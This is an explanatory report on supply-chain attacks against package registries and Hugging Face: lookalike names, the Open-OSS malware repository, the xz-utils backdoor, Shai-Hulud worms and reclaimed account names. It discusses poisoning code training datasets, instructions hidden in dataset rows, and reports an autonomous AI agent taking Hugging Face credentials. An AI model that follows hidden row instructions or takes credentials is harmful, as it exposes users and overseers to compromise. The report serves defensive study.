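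Nearly every variant has a plausible honest purpose, and several real datasets fit the same patterns. The Hugging Face team's HuggingFaceH4/CodeAlpaca_20K differs from the original by an underscore and a capital letter. Flower Labs, which makes software for training models across many machines, has a copy at flwrlabs/code-alpaca-20k. The name theblackcat102/evol-codealpaca-v1 adds a prefix and a suffix because its author used Code Alpaca as the starting point for a set of harder tasks. A detector for lookalike names could flag all three.

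In *I see models being a whole other thing*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 108 Hugging Face users and examined 14,296 model names. Their findings help explain why names on a hub look so alike. Unlike most package names, a model's name often records its architecture, its size and something about its training data. In bert-base-uncased, "bert" is the architecture, "base" is the size, and "uncased" means that the model ignores capital letters. Their list of ten of the most downloaded models in September 2024 includes both clip-vit-large-patch14 and clip-vit-base-patch32. Both are genuine models, and users can tell them apart by the small differences in their names.

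The study covers models, but code datasets are named in a similar way. The "20k" in CodeAlpaca-20k is the approximate number of tasks, and "v1" at the end of a name implies that a later version will follow. People who clean, translate or shorten a dataset usually keep the old name and add to it, which credits the original and helps others find the copy.

No naming system explains why a PyPI package would be called "request" or "requests2", so these near-copies of requests call for more suspicion than similar names on Hugging Face. Still, package names can resemble each other for innocent reasons. npm's most popular packages include both color-convert and color-name. Neupane and colleagues' detection rules matched 360,333 pairs of npm packages in which a little-used name resembled a popular one, and most of those were presumably innocent too. But a user who avoided every near-copy of a famous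 name would lose little on PyPI, while doing the same on Hugging Face would rule out a great deal of ordinary work.

Plain typing errors are a smaller danger for datasets than for packages. Under Phylum's method, which leaves hyphens alone, CodeAlpaca-20k has 37 misspellings and sahil2801 has 26. An attacker can't use any of the 37 with the real owner's name, because only sahil2801 can create a repository in that namespace. Somebody who types "sahil2801/CodeAlpca-20k" gets an error. That leaves the 26 misspelled owners, and few people type such an address by hand when they can copy it from the dataset's page. (The exact address is available to an attacker only if the owner loses or abandons it, a risk that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described for models.)

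An attacker with a fake Code Alpaca would therefore do better to target people who search for the dataset. The search results show many similar names under owners that a newcomer doesn't recognise. The attacker could copy the dataset's name exactly, leaving no misspelling to notice, and would only need a respectable-looking owner name.

### Counting lookalikes on Hugging Face

Ningyuan Li and four colleagues presented the first large count of lookalikes on Hugging Face at the Internetware conference in June 2025. They compared 219,812 datasets with the 100 top trending ones and found 625 lookalikes. In a sample of these, 42.2% showed signs of intentional impersonation. They also compared about a million models with the 100 most downloaded, and examined the names of 127,011 organisations. The last column of the table multiplies the number of lookalikes of each kind by the percentage in the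 column before it. For datasets, this assumes that the sample was representative.

| | Number examined | Lookalikes | Share of all examined | Share of lookalikes judged suspicious | Implied number |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 0.15% | 10.4% | about 164 |
| datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 0.28% | 42.2% | about 264 |
| organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 0.24% | 4.8% | 14 or 15 |

About one dataset in 350 was thus a lookalike, and about one in 830 appeared to be a deliberate imitation. These shares are small, but the comparison covered only 100 targets, so each had about six lookalikes on average. The true number could be higher, because a dataset can be widely used without trending. For example, a fake copy of Code Alpaca, which dates from 2023, would probably not have been counted.

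The table does not show that datasets are the most dangerous of the three, because the researchers used a different test in each row. For models they looked for "suspicious and harmful characteristics", and for organisations they required explicit malicious intent. For datasets they looked for signs of intentional impersonation, which is a weaker test. A person can deliberately copy a dataset's name and description for reasons unrelated to an attack, such as keeping a backup, practising uploading or attracting attention to their own account.

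The 42.2% figure suggests that a few hundred datasets have owners who seem to want people to mistake them for someone else's. Even that calls for caution, because about three quarters of the suspicious-looking packages that ConfuGuard's developers reviewed by hand turned out to be benign. Impersonation also does not establish that anything is wrong with the data. The 42.2% are not confirmed cases of malware or data poisoning, and the figure does not measure how many people downloaded the copies or trained a model on them. The Internetware team reported the suspicious repositories to Hugging Face.

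### Badges, likes and downloads

If a dataset's name proves little, a user has to rely on other signs, such as the owner's identity. Hugging Face lets an organisation earn a verified badge by proving that it controls a web domain, such as its company's website. In early 2023, Jiang and colleagues found in their study of model reuse that 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%) had done so. A user could not treat a missing badge as a warning, because nearly all honest organisations lacked one.

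Impostors have used this gap. According to OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands of Malicious Files to Hugging Face Repository*, the security start-up Protect AI found fake accounts in the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX and Ericsson. One model was falsely presented as coming from the genetic testing company 23andMe, and people downloaded it thousands of times before anyone noticed. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), by 5stars217, a researcher who had used malicious models in security tests, argues that such attacks are practical mainly because of how organisations work on Hugging Face. The researcher expected most malicious models to sit unopened among all the others, and worried more about how easy the site made it to mislead engineers into using them.

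People also judge a repository by its popularity. Hugging Face shows each repository's downloads and likes, and lists trending repositories. In May 2026 an attacker manipulated all three.

In late April, OpenAI published Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, at openai/privacy-filter. Soon afterwards, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF about the model. The instructions differed only in telling users to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems.

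The loader first printed fake training messages to look like a normal program for a model. It then called a function whose name suggested that it checked the files for damage, but which fetched a command from a public text-sharing website and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could change the command at any time without touching the repository, so a scan of the repository's files would not have shown what the loader would do. On Windows, the command led to a program that took screenshots and stole saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and login details for other servers. On Mac and Linux, it failed silently.

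In less than 18 hours the repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, and was first on the trending list. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". For the likes, the account names are strong evidence of this. All but 10 of the 667 accounts had names that fitted one of two patterns, either a first name, a surname and three digits (504 accounts) or an adjective, a noun and four digits (153 accounts). Some of the accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six other repositories with nearly the same malicious loader in April.

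The evidence that the downloads were inflated is more circumstantial. The repository had an unknown owner, yet it recorded 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, or nearly four every second. A program can download the same file repeatedly, and heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that the attackers probably generated some of the downloads themselves to push the repository up the ranking. Nobody has published an estimate of how many downloads were genuine. There must have been fewer victims than genuine downloads, because the file could only harm people who ran it on Windows. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

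The inflated numbers made up for the obscurity of the attacker's new account. The trending list showed the fake to people who had not searched for it, and the high download count made it look as if many others had already tried it safely.

The model's name was an exact copy, and the owner's name, "Open-OSS", sounded like a group that shares open-source software. Press reports, including heise's, call the attack typosquatting, but it is closer to impersonation squatting, because "Open-OSS" is unlikely to be a mistyping of "openai". Anthfu's repositories used hub conventions differently. One was called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF, which looks like any other long, technical name for a model adapted from another.

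HiddenLayer also found a possible link to package attacks. In April, a web domain from the Open-OSS attack had served other malware that contacted a server already known from a typosquatting attack on npm. Shared servers don't prove that the same people were responsible, since criminals rent and sell them. But attackers who had learned to imitate packages could plausibly be trying the same thing on a hub.

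Open-OSS/privacy-filter was a model repository, and no similar case with a lookalike dataset seems to be publicly known. The method would easily work for datasets too, because they also have likes, download counts and a trending list. A fake dataset would be harder to spot in one respect. A careful user might have wondered why they had to run start.bat to try a model, but users would load a fake Code Alpaca with the same line of code as the real one. A fake meant to poison models could also copy the original description and most of the original answers.

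## xz-utils, 2021 to 2024: trust earned through years of useful work

right9ctrl did at most a few weeks of harmless work before attacking event-stream's users. Someone using the name Jia Tan worked on xz-utils for more than two years, sending patches, writing tests and publishing releases. In February 2024 they used the position this had earned them to hide a backdoor (again in the ordinary security sense) that could eventually have opened millions of Linux machines.

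xz-utils compresses files, and other programs can do the same by loading its library, liblzma. Lasse Collin designed the file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008, and in 2022 he was still looking after the project as an unpaid hobby. Most people get xz-utils through a Linux distribution such as Debian or Fedora. A distribution's developers collect the source code of thousands of projects, compile it and deliver the result to users. They do much the same job as a package registry, except that they choose what goes in.

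Przymus and Durieux (2025) describe xz-utils in *Wolves in the Repository* as a quiet project with a single developer and about ten active people in its chat channel. They think the attacker probably chose it for that reason, and because systemd, the program that starts and stops services on most Linux systems, depended on the project's library, liblzma.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins on 29 October 2021, when Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a small settings file for text editors. The patches that followed look harmless even in hindsight, and by late April 2022 Collin had accepted four of them. According to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, the account wrote more than 500 patches for several projects, including xz. In 2021, Jia Tan also changed a project called libarchive, replacing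 a safe function for printing text with a less safe one. *XZ Utils Backdoor*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, relays the view that this looks suspicious in retrospect, but it could also have been a careless mistake.

In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long to be merged. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future, because his resources were too limited. Kumar replied that there would be no progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues, among other things, limited what he could do. Two weeks later Ens wrote that they were sorry to hear this, "but the community desires more", and suggested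 that Collin give up one of the two versions. On 29 June Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably false identities. Cox cites the security journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that the Proton Mail accounts had encryption keys created on the day of their first message or a few days earlier. Users can replace these keys, so the accounts may have been older. Securelist found similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan. This evidence is circumstantial, and a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that coincidence was possible.

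It is also hard to tell how much the emails mattered. Cox writes that the pressure worked, but Collin had already mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages arrived. Months of good patches may have persuaded him even without the emails from Kumar and Ens.

By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan was adding changes to the repository directly. In January 2023 Collin published his last release before the attack, and on 18 March Jia Tan published their first, version 5.4.2. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan did most of the maintenance that year, including translations and the automatic builds. Jia Tan also arranged to receive the reports on xz from oss-fuzz, a Google service that looks for faults in open-source programs.

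In June 2023 a newcomer, Hans Jansen, proposed a way for liblzma to choose the fastest version of a function when it starts. Collin and Jia Tan accepted the change, and the backdoor later relied on it. Przymus and Durieux say it is unclear whether the proposal was part of the attack. Jansen returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version, which makes an innocent explanation harder to believe.

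Nobody has publicly established who was behind these names. Jia Tan made the malicious changes at times of day that didn't match their earlier work. Securelist offers several explanations, which it labels as speculation. A team may have shared the account, or one person may have been in a hurry. Jia Tan may even have earned the position honestly before someone manipulated them in early 2024, in which case Kumar and Ens could have been real, impatient users.

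### The backdoored releases

The attacker's target was sshd, the OpenSSH program that lets people log in to a server remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified sshd to notify systemd when it started, and the systemd library they added for this loaded liblzma. Code in a compression library could therefore run inside the login program. The backdoor replaced a function that sshd used to check login keys, so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the server without logging in. Arch Linux and other distributions that had not modified sshd were not exposed in this way.

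Jia Tan added the hidden code on 23 February 2024 and published version 5.6.0 the next day. Within two days, that version was in Debian's unstable edition, which developers and enthusiasts use to try new software. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to get it into the next Fedora release.

On 29 February a developer proposed that the systemd library stop loading liblzma automatically, which would have cut the backdoor's route to sshd. Early in March, Red Hat's distributions started to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that finds memory faults. Jia Tan published a supposed fix unrelated to the cause, quietly corrected the backdoor, and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Jansen and two other unknown accounts then pressed Debian to adopt it, citing the Valgrind errors as the reason to hurry.

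### Why nobody saw it in the source

The malicious code came in two parts, and each was somewhere that reviewers had little reason to look.

The larger part of the backdoor was in binary test files. xz's developers keep compressed files, some of them deliberately damaged, to check that the program handles them correctly. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's notes explained that people had made many of these files by hand, byte by byte, so there was no better source code for them than the files themselves. Anyone who opened Jia Tan's new files would have expected to see unreadable data. The one clue was that none of the tests in version 5.6.0 used the new files, as Freund (2024) points out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

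The other part was a script that unpacked the hidden code and inserted it into the library during compilation. The attacker left the script out of the public repository and put it only in the release archive, which a maintainer prepares by hand and distributions download. The flatmap-stream attacker had also exploited a difference between the repository and the published package on npm. Differences between xz's repository and its release archive were normal, because release archives usually include extra files that build tools generate. The script also did nothing unless someone was building a package for a Debian-like or Red Hat-like distribution on a common type of processor, so a developer who compiled xz at home to examine it would have got a clean copy.

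Checking signatures would not have helped either. Collin, whose username is Larhzu, writes in his statement *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed both archives. The signatures were genuine, and the signer was a maintainer. Collin also writes that removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping eight commits. Przymus and Durieux's dataset has 1,020 commits, so a reviewer who picked commits at random would probably have found only good work.

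### What Freund noticed

Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, was measuring the speed of some software and wanted his computer as idle as possible. He saw that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately because the usernames were wrong. He traced the processor use to liblzma, but his tool did not show which function was responsible. Then he remembered an odd Valgrind warning from automated tests of PostgreSQL a few weeks earlier.

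In a comment in *A backdoor in xz*, on the news site LWN, andresfreund (2024) wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences" and that he hadn't noticed any delay when logging in, although retellings often say he did. When he later timed a failed login, it took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. He alerted Debian and a private security list on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

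The extra half second came from the way the backdoor searched the computer's memory for the functions it needed. With a more efficient search, the backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The attacker had also designed it to stay inactive when it detected some of the tools programmers use to examine a running program. Freund happened to be running Debian's unstable edition, and he knew how to investigate a program he hadn't written.

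Luck helped protect users, but so did the distributions' practice of testing new versions before general release. After a month, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 had mostly reached only pre-release editions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's administrator argued that Freund could find the backdoor only because the project was open. That seems partly right, since access to the source let him complete his investigation, though he had not begun it by reading the source.

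### Other projects and old copies

Less than three weeks later, the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation, which both support open-source projects, jointly warned that the xz attack might not be an isolated incident (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*). OpenJS had received a series of similar emails under different names, asking it to update a popular JavaScript project to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities. The senders wanted to become maintainers although they had done little for the project. OpenJS gave none of them access, and it spotted a similar pattern in two other JavaScript projects that it did not host.

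These approaches were much cruder than Jia Tan's, since the senders asked for control without first doing the work. Nobody has shown that they planned to add malicious code. In their warning, Ginn and Arasaratnam list signs such as false urgency, endorsements from unknown people and unreadable files in a proposed change, and they advise maintainers to notice when a conversation makes them feel inadequate. Collin might have found that advice useful in 2022. But real users can be rude and impatient too, and Ginn and Arasaratnam concede that their technical recommendations would not stop a persistent attacker.

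Another response is to check who contributors are. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a government summit about software supply chains, records that participants thought it important to identify the people who develop and provide software. Jia Tan would have done well on a light check, with a name and a long public record of accepted work. A check of legal identity might have deterred them, but it would also exclude honest developers who prefer a pseudonym.

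Collin published clean versions on 29 May 2024, but copies of the backdoor remained. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reports a search of Docker Hub, where developers share images (ready-made bundles of an operating system and programs). The security company still found the backdoor in 12 Debian images from March 2024 and in two dozen more that other people had built on them. Four of those two dozen had the newest tag available, so not all of them were old versions.

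The true number could be much higher, because Binarly searched only a small part of Docker Hub and checked only Debian images and one layer of images built on them. The practical danger is limited, since an attacker would need the secret key and network access to a container running the login service. Debian's maintainers declined to remove their images, which they regard as "historical artifacts", according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*.

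Poisoned rows could similarly survive in copies of a dataset and in models trained on it. They might be harder to trace than the xz backdoor, because Binarly knew what the backdoor's code looked like and could search for it. If someone had used a language model to rewrite Code Alpaca's tasks, as WizardCoder did, a search for the original wording could miss rewritten versions of a poisoned row. Whether the poison would survive the rewriting would depend on what it was.

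### Outside contributions to a code dataset

An outsider can offer help to a dataset's owner much as Jia Tan did to Collin. Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* explains that other users can propose changes to a repository unless its owner turns pull requests off. The proposed version stays in the same repository under a separate label, and a tab shows which files differ. A contributor can edit a small text file in a web browser. The forum thread *I have a question about the datasets pull requests* also describes uploading a new file to replace the old one, and cloning the repository to make the change with Git.

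Nobody seems to have published a count of code datasets that regularly accept rows from strangers. In the public examples, contributors mainly change the format. In January 2024 a Hugging Face employee replaced the loading script of google/code_x_glue_cc_code_refinement, a dataset about fixing bugs, with Parquet files (albertvillanova, 2024, *Convert dataset to Parquet*). The employee opened and merged the pull request the same day, and nobody else commented. Trusting a hub employee with this is reasonable, but the episode shows that a dataset can change without visible review by a second person.

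A similar proposal, albertvillanova's *Convert dataset to Parquet*, covers code_x_glue_ct_code_to_text, a related dataset that pairs functions in six programming languages with descriptions of what they do. The proposal adds 20 Parquet files with just over a million rows in total. For each file, the comparison page shows a reviewer three lines: the version of the storage format, a hash and the size in bytes. The 167,288 training examples for Go take up three lines, and all 20 files take up 60. The page shows all 298 lines of the old loading script and its two helper files, which the proposal deletes.

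The hub had a good reason to ask for such conversions, since loading scripts could run a stranger's code. But a reviewer can read the old script and not the new data, at least on that page. Owners may also not check carefully. When a user offered to convert a popular dataset unrelated to code, the owner thanked them and wrote in the discussion of shivakhiyani's *Convert dataset to Parquet* that they hadn't "thoroughly checked all the functional correctness" but would merge it for now. Nothing suggests that this contribution was dishonest, but an attacker would benefit from the same response. Collin had similarly little time.

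The owner can easily check that a conversion is honest by loading the old and new versions and comparing them with a short program, which should find no differences in the rows. If the dataset needs a loading script, the owner must first run it in an old version of the library.

New rows are harder to check, because there is nothing to compare them with. Suppose that a contributor offers the owner of Code Alpaca 5,000 more generated tasks, and has poisoned the answers to 20 of them. Each poisoned row has a chance of 1 − n/5000 of escaping an owner who reads n rows at random, so the chance that the owner sees at least one is about

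1 − (1 − n/5000)²⁰

An owner who reads 50 rows has an 18% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read about 700 to raise that chance to 95%. They would also have to recognise the problem, and code that stores passwords weakly can look ordinary. A small number of poisoned rows may be enough to influence a model.

A poisoned row in a code dataset therefore only partly resembles xz's test files. The test files were unreadable, while anyone who opens the dataset file can read the row. The row is hard to find because there are so many others. The attack on xz also needed a second, hidden script to turn the test files into a working program, whereas a poisoned row needs none because the training program reads every row anyway.

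An attacker can also easily justify large changes to generated data. When Jia Tan replaced the two malicious test files in March 2024, they said that the originals came from random data on their own machine, and that the new files used a fixed seed (a starting number that makes random results repeatable) so that others could reproduce them. Someone who replaced thousands of generated answers in a dataset could give almost the same explanation. People often regenerate data, for example to use a better model, and every answer may change when they do.

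### Whether a patient attacker would bother

There seems to be no public case of someone earning a dataset owner's trust with honest contributions and then poisoning the data, possibly because attackers have easier options.

Jia Tan could not have published a new compression library instead, because nothing would have loaded it into sshd. They needed xz, or one of the few other projects in the same position, and to get into xz they needed Collin's trust. By contrast, a developer who is fine-tuning a model can choose among many datasets, and publishing another is free. Hugging Face's *Share a dataset to the Hub* describes it as "just a drag and drop away".

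But a new dataset from an unknown account will usually have few users. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, found that more than 70% of models on Hugging Face had no downloads, and that activity on the 65,761 datasets they examined was also concentrated in a few repositories. An attacker still needs a reputation, but could build one instead of borrowing someone else's. They might publish several useful code datasets, answer questions about them for a year, and poison one after people had started to rely on it. This would take patience, as the xz campaign did, but the attacker would not have to persuade a maintainer like Collin, and no other maintainer would be there to look at the changes. Language models have also made it much easier to produce a decent code dataset.

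Most repositories don't have much of a team to join, either. Osborne and colleagues found that 89% of the developers in their network of model repositories had not collaborated with anyone else there, and an earlier study they cite found a median of one developer per model. If datasets are similar, many have a single maintainer, as xz did. That maintainer might welcome help, but a stranger would have few chances to do two years of useful work on a dataset that seldom changes.

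Spending years earning trust makes more sense when the attacker wants to reach a particular company that already trains on a certain dataset, or when a large group prepares the data together. BigScience, an open project to build a language model, had more than 1,000 volunteers from over 70 countries and made its own training dataset, ROOTS. BigCode is a similar project for models that write code. In such projects, a newcomer can do real work alongside people they have never met, and others will use the result because they trust the project. Przymus and Durieux expect automation to make long campaigns like the one against xz simpler, and an attacker with capable AI agents could try to earn trust in many projects at once.

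## Repositories taken over without the owner's consent

An attacker can take over a repository without winning anyone's trust, either by stealing a maintainer's token or by registering a name that its owner has given up. The real owner may not notice. With a stolen token, the attacker can publish within seconds, whereas Jia Tan worked for more than a year to earn the right to publish xz-utils.

### The Shai-Hulud worm

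In September 2025, attackers automated the theft of npm tokens with a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. It is known as Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*. According to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026), an article about the work of the security company Sygnia, the attackers usually begin with one maintainer of a popular package. They trick that person into giving up a password or token, or exploit a weakness in the way the project makes its releases. The worm then spreads in four steps:

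1. A developer installs an infected package, and its install hook starts the worm.
2. The worm searches the machine for secrets, such as npm and GitHub tokens and passwords for cloud services.
3. If it finds an npm token, it looks up the packages that the token's owner can publish.
4. It adds itself and an install hook to those packages, raises the last number of each version and publishes them.

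Projects that accept a range of versions then get the infected one at their next fresh installation. If their developers also publish packages, the worm spreads to those. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes the same loop in later attacks and adds that the installation finishes normally, so most developers never notice. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages after the first outbreak.

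Whether such a worm grows or dies out depends on how many new publishers it reaches through each one it has infected. Suppose that N other publishers install the infected versions before npm removes them, that the hook runs on a share a of their machines, and that a share t of those machines holds a usable token. Each infected publisher then leads on average to

R = N × a × t

new ones, and the worm grows while R is above 1. If 50 publishers install the package, the hook runs for 80% of them and a tenth of those have a token, R is 4. At that rate, the fifth round of infections would add about a thousand publishers. Real outbreaks slow down sooner, because many publishers depend on the same packages and npm removes the bad versions.

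Cleaning up also takes more than deleting a package. Sygnia handled cases in which a company had published infected packages to its customers and also used them internally, so restoring a rebuilt system could bring the worm back.

### TanStack, May 2026

Tokens that expire within minutes are useless to a worm that finds them in old files, but they do not stop every attack. TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools for building websites, already published its packages with such tokens. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of TanStack's own report.

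Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* lists the three weaknesses that the attacker combined. GitHub can run a project's automated jobs whenever an outsider proposes a change, and one of TanStack's jobs ran these proposals with too many privileges. The attacker's proposal could therefore write malicious files to TanStack's cache, which stores files for later jobs. When the genuine release job loaded the malicious files, their code read the publishing token from the machine's memory and used it to publish malicious versions. The attacker never edited the release job, and the malicious versions carried TanStack's real publishing identity.

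TanStack was partly lucky because the malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack easier to notice, according to devtake's account of the same report. TanStack had no internal alarm and heard about the compromise from an outsider. Seven people could publish its packages, and a token stolen from any of them would have been enough for an attack.

The attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* traces the campaign to April, when it targeted packages related to the business software company SAP. The article reports that the May wave also hit packages tied to UiPath, Mistral AI and OpenSearch. Counts for that wave range from more than 160 npm and PyPI packages in about five hours to 400 or more in Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026), published the day after the TanStack attack. Part of the difference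 may come from counting versions instead of packages, since each TanStack package had two malicious versions.

The damage could spread from the packages to companies further down the supply chain, as it did to Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the intrusion stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not reach its customers' production systems.

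The counts are also uncertain for ChainDrop, a variant of the worm that appeared in August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives the higher figure in its title. Both articles came out on 5 August. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the security company Aikido found four new npm releases containing a Shai-Hulud program that researchers had already documented but npm's malware scanning had missed.

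Most newly discovered malicious packages are still ones that attackers created to be malicious, such as lookalikes, but most of the popular ones are legitimate packages that attackers took over. Among malicious packages with more than 10,000 weekly downloads in the surge that began in late April, OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) attributes 64% to the group behind Mini Shai-Hulud. The share was 84% for packages with at least a million downloads. These figures come from the company's own threat database, which may cover well-known attacks better than obscure ones.

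### A stolen token on Hugging Face

The same worms could easily steal Hugging Face tokens. According to Semgrep, Mini Shai-Hulud had infected PyTorch Lightning, a PyPI package for training models, before it reached TanStack. Many PyTorch Lightning users probably have accounts on the hub. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reports that the worm now searches 469 places for credentials, including the settings of AI tools. Hugging Face's login command saves the user's token in a text file in a standard folder, so a worm's author would know where to look.

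An ordinary write token lets its holder change every repository that the account can change, including those of its organisations. A fine-grained token limits this to chosen repositories. If someone stole an ordinary write token from the owner of Code Alpaca, they could rewrite the dataset's answers in a single commit. That commit would carry the owner's name, so a careful user would not see the unfamiliar name that might alert them after a handover.

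In late 2023 the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens that people had left in public code. It found more than 1,600 that still worked, including 655 that allowed writing. Since June 2026, Hugging Face users have been able to publish from an automated build without storing a token, according to the company's *Changelog* (2026), but the TanStack attack shows that this is not a complete protection.

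Thieves can also attack the hub itself. BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets* describes a theft from Spaces, the company's service for hosting small applications, after which Hugging Face revoked tokens and urged users to switch to fine-grained ones. In a later attack, in July 2026, an autonomous AI agent took several credentials that the company's own services used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agent altered public models or datasets, and recommends that users replace their tokens as a precaution. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that the agent may have been able to make an unauthorised release even if it did not make one.

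A thief with many tokens could poison many datasets, but the poisoned files would not steal more tokens. Loading a JSON or Parquet file does not execute any code it contains, so in the worm formula a is zero, and R is therefore zero too, however many people download the dataset. Poisoned rows can still spread when people copy them into new datasets, but each copy requires a person's decision or a program written to do the copying.

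Old versions of the `datasets` library, however, still run loading scripts, and the July intruder got in through a dataset that made Hugging Face's own servers run code. Models can also carry code, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog found fake models that steal credentials from anyone who loads them with remote code allowed. JFrog found no real victims, but such malware would only have to upload infected models with each stolen token to become a worm. A worm might also spread through AI agents, since an agent that reads a dataset while holding a write token could follow instructions hidden in a row.

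A more likely danger for plain datasets is a worm that spreads through packages and changes datasets along the way. It could spread the way existing package worms do, with some extra code to use the Hugging Face tokens it finds. Nobody seems to have reported such a worm.

### Names that become free again on Hugging Face

Saraf and Balassiano found that after someone deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name. The new owner could then recreate the old repositories at the same addresses, and programs that still contained those addresses would download the new owner's files.

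The redirects that Hugging Face sets up after a transfer made the problem harder to notice. Suppose a laboratory moves its models to a new organisation and then deletes the old one. The old addresses keep working, so nobody has a reason to update their code. But if a stranger registers the old name and creates a model at one of those addresses, the redirect stops and requests go to the stranger's model, with no interruption for users. If the laboratory had deleted its models instead of moving them, programs would have failed with a "not found" error until someone claimed the name, and the error would have warned their developers.

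Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services that let customers run Hugging Face models with a few clicks. They searched Google's Vertex AI for models that Google still listed as verified although the author's account no longer existed. They registered one of these account names, recreated the model and added code that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on a machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to its container, the isolated environment in which it ran. The container had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

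The same method worked in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave the researchers the permissions of the endpoint, the machine that serves the model, and thus initial access to a customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code from the repositories after each test. They also searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models whose names a stranger could claim.

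Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared, and prevents customers from deploying them. The scans might miss a stranger who registers a missing author's name before the next one, unless Google also checks that the account still belongs to the same owner. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no change at either company and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

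All of the tests used models, but the weakness should also apply to datasets, because a single account name covers both. According to the reply in the forum thread *How to change your username*, an organisation's username is the namespace for its models, datasets and Spaces. If the owner of Code Alpaca deleted their account and the name became free, a stranger could publish a new dataset at sahil2801/CodeAlpaca-20k, and every old tutorial would lead to it. Only programs that specified a particular commit would be safe, because the new repository would not contain it and the download would fail. Nobody appears to have demonstrated the attack with a dataset.

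It is unclear whether Hugging Face still releases the names of deleted accounts. The company does not seem to have announced a change. In the same thread, from July 2026, the person who replied said one possible reason for a rejected request was that the hub keeps the deleted name reserved, but they do not work for the company and were guessing. They also found no documentation of what happens to an organisation's old name after it changes its name.

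There was an innocent reason to let people reuse deleted names. In *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, users who had misnamed their accounts asked staff to delete them, and the staff member who did so invited one user to "start over". Reserving every deleted name forever would have stopped these users from getting the names they wanted. The hub could probably still allow such cases by reserving a name only if other people had downloaded something from the account.

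### Deleted names on npm and PyPI

Most names on npm and PyPI belong to a single package, so deleting one package usually frees only one name. Neither registry reserves every deleted name, but both prevent a new owner from replacing the exact files that earlier users downloaded.

| Service | What a deletion can release | Limits on reuse |
|--|--|--|
| npm | the name of one package | a 24-hour wait; old version numbers stay blocked |
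| PyPI | the name of one package | old file names stay blocked |
| Hugging Face, as of 2025 | every address under the deleted account | none reported by Saraf and Balassiano |

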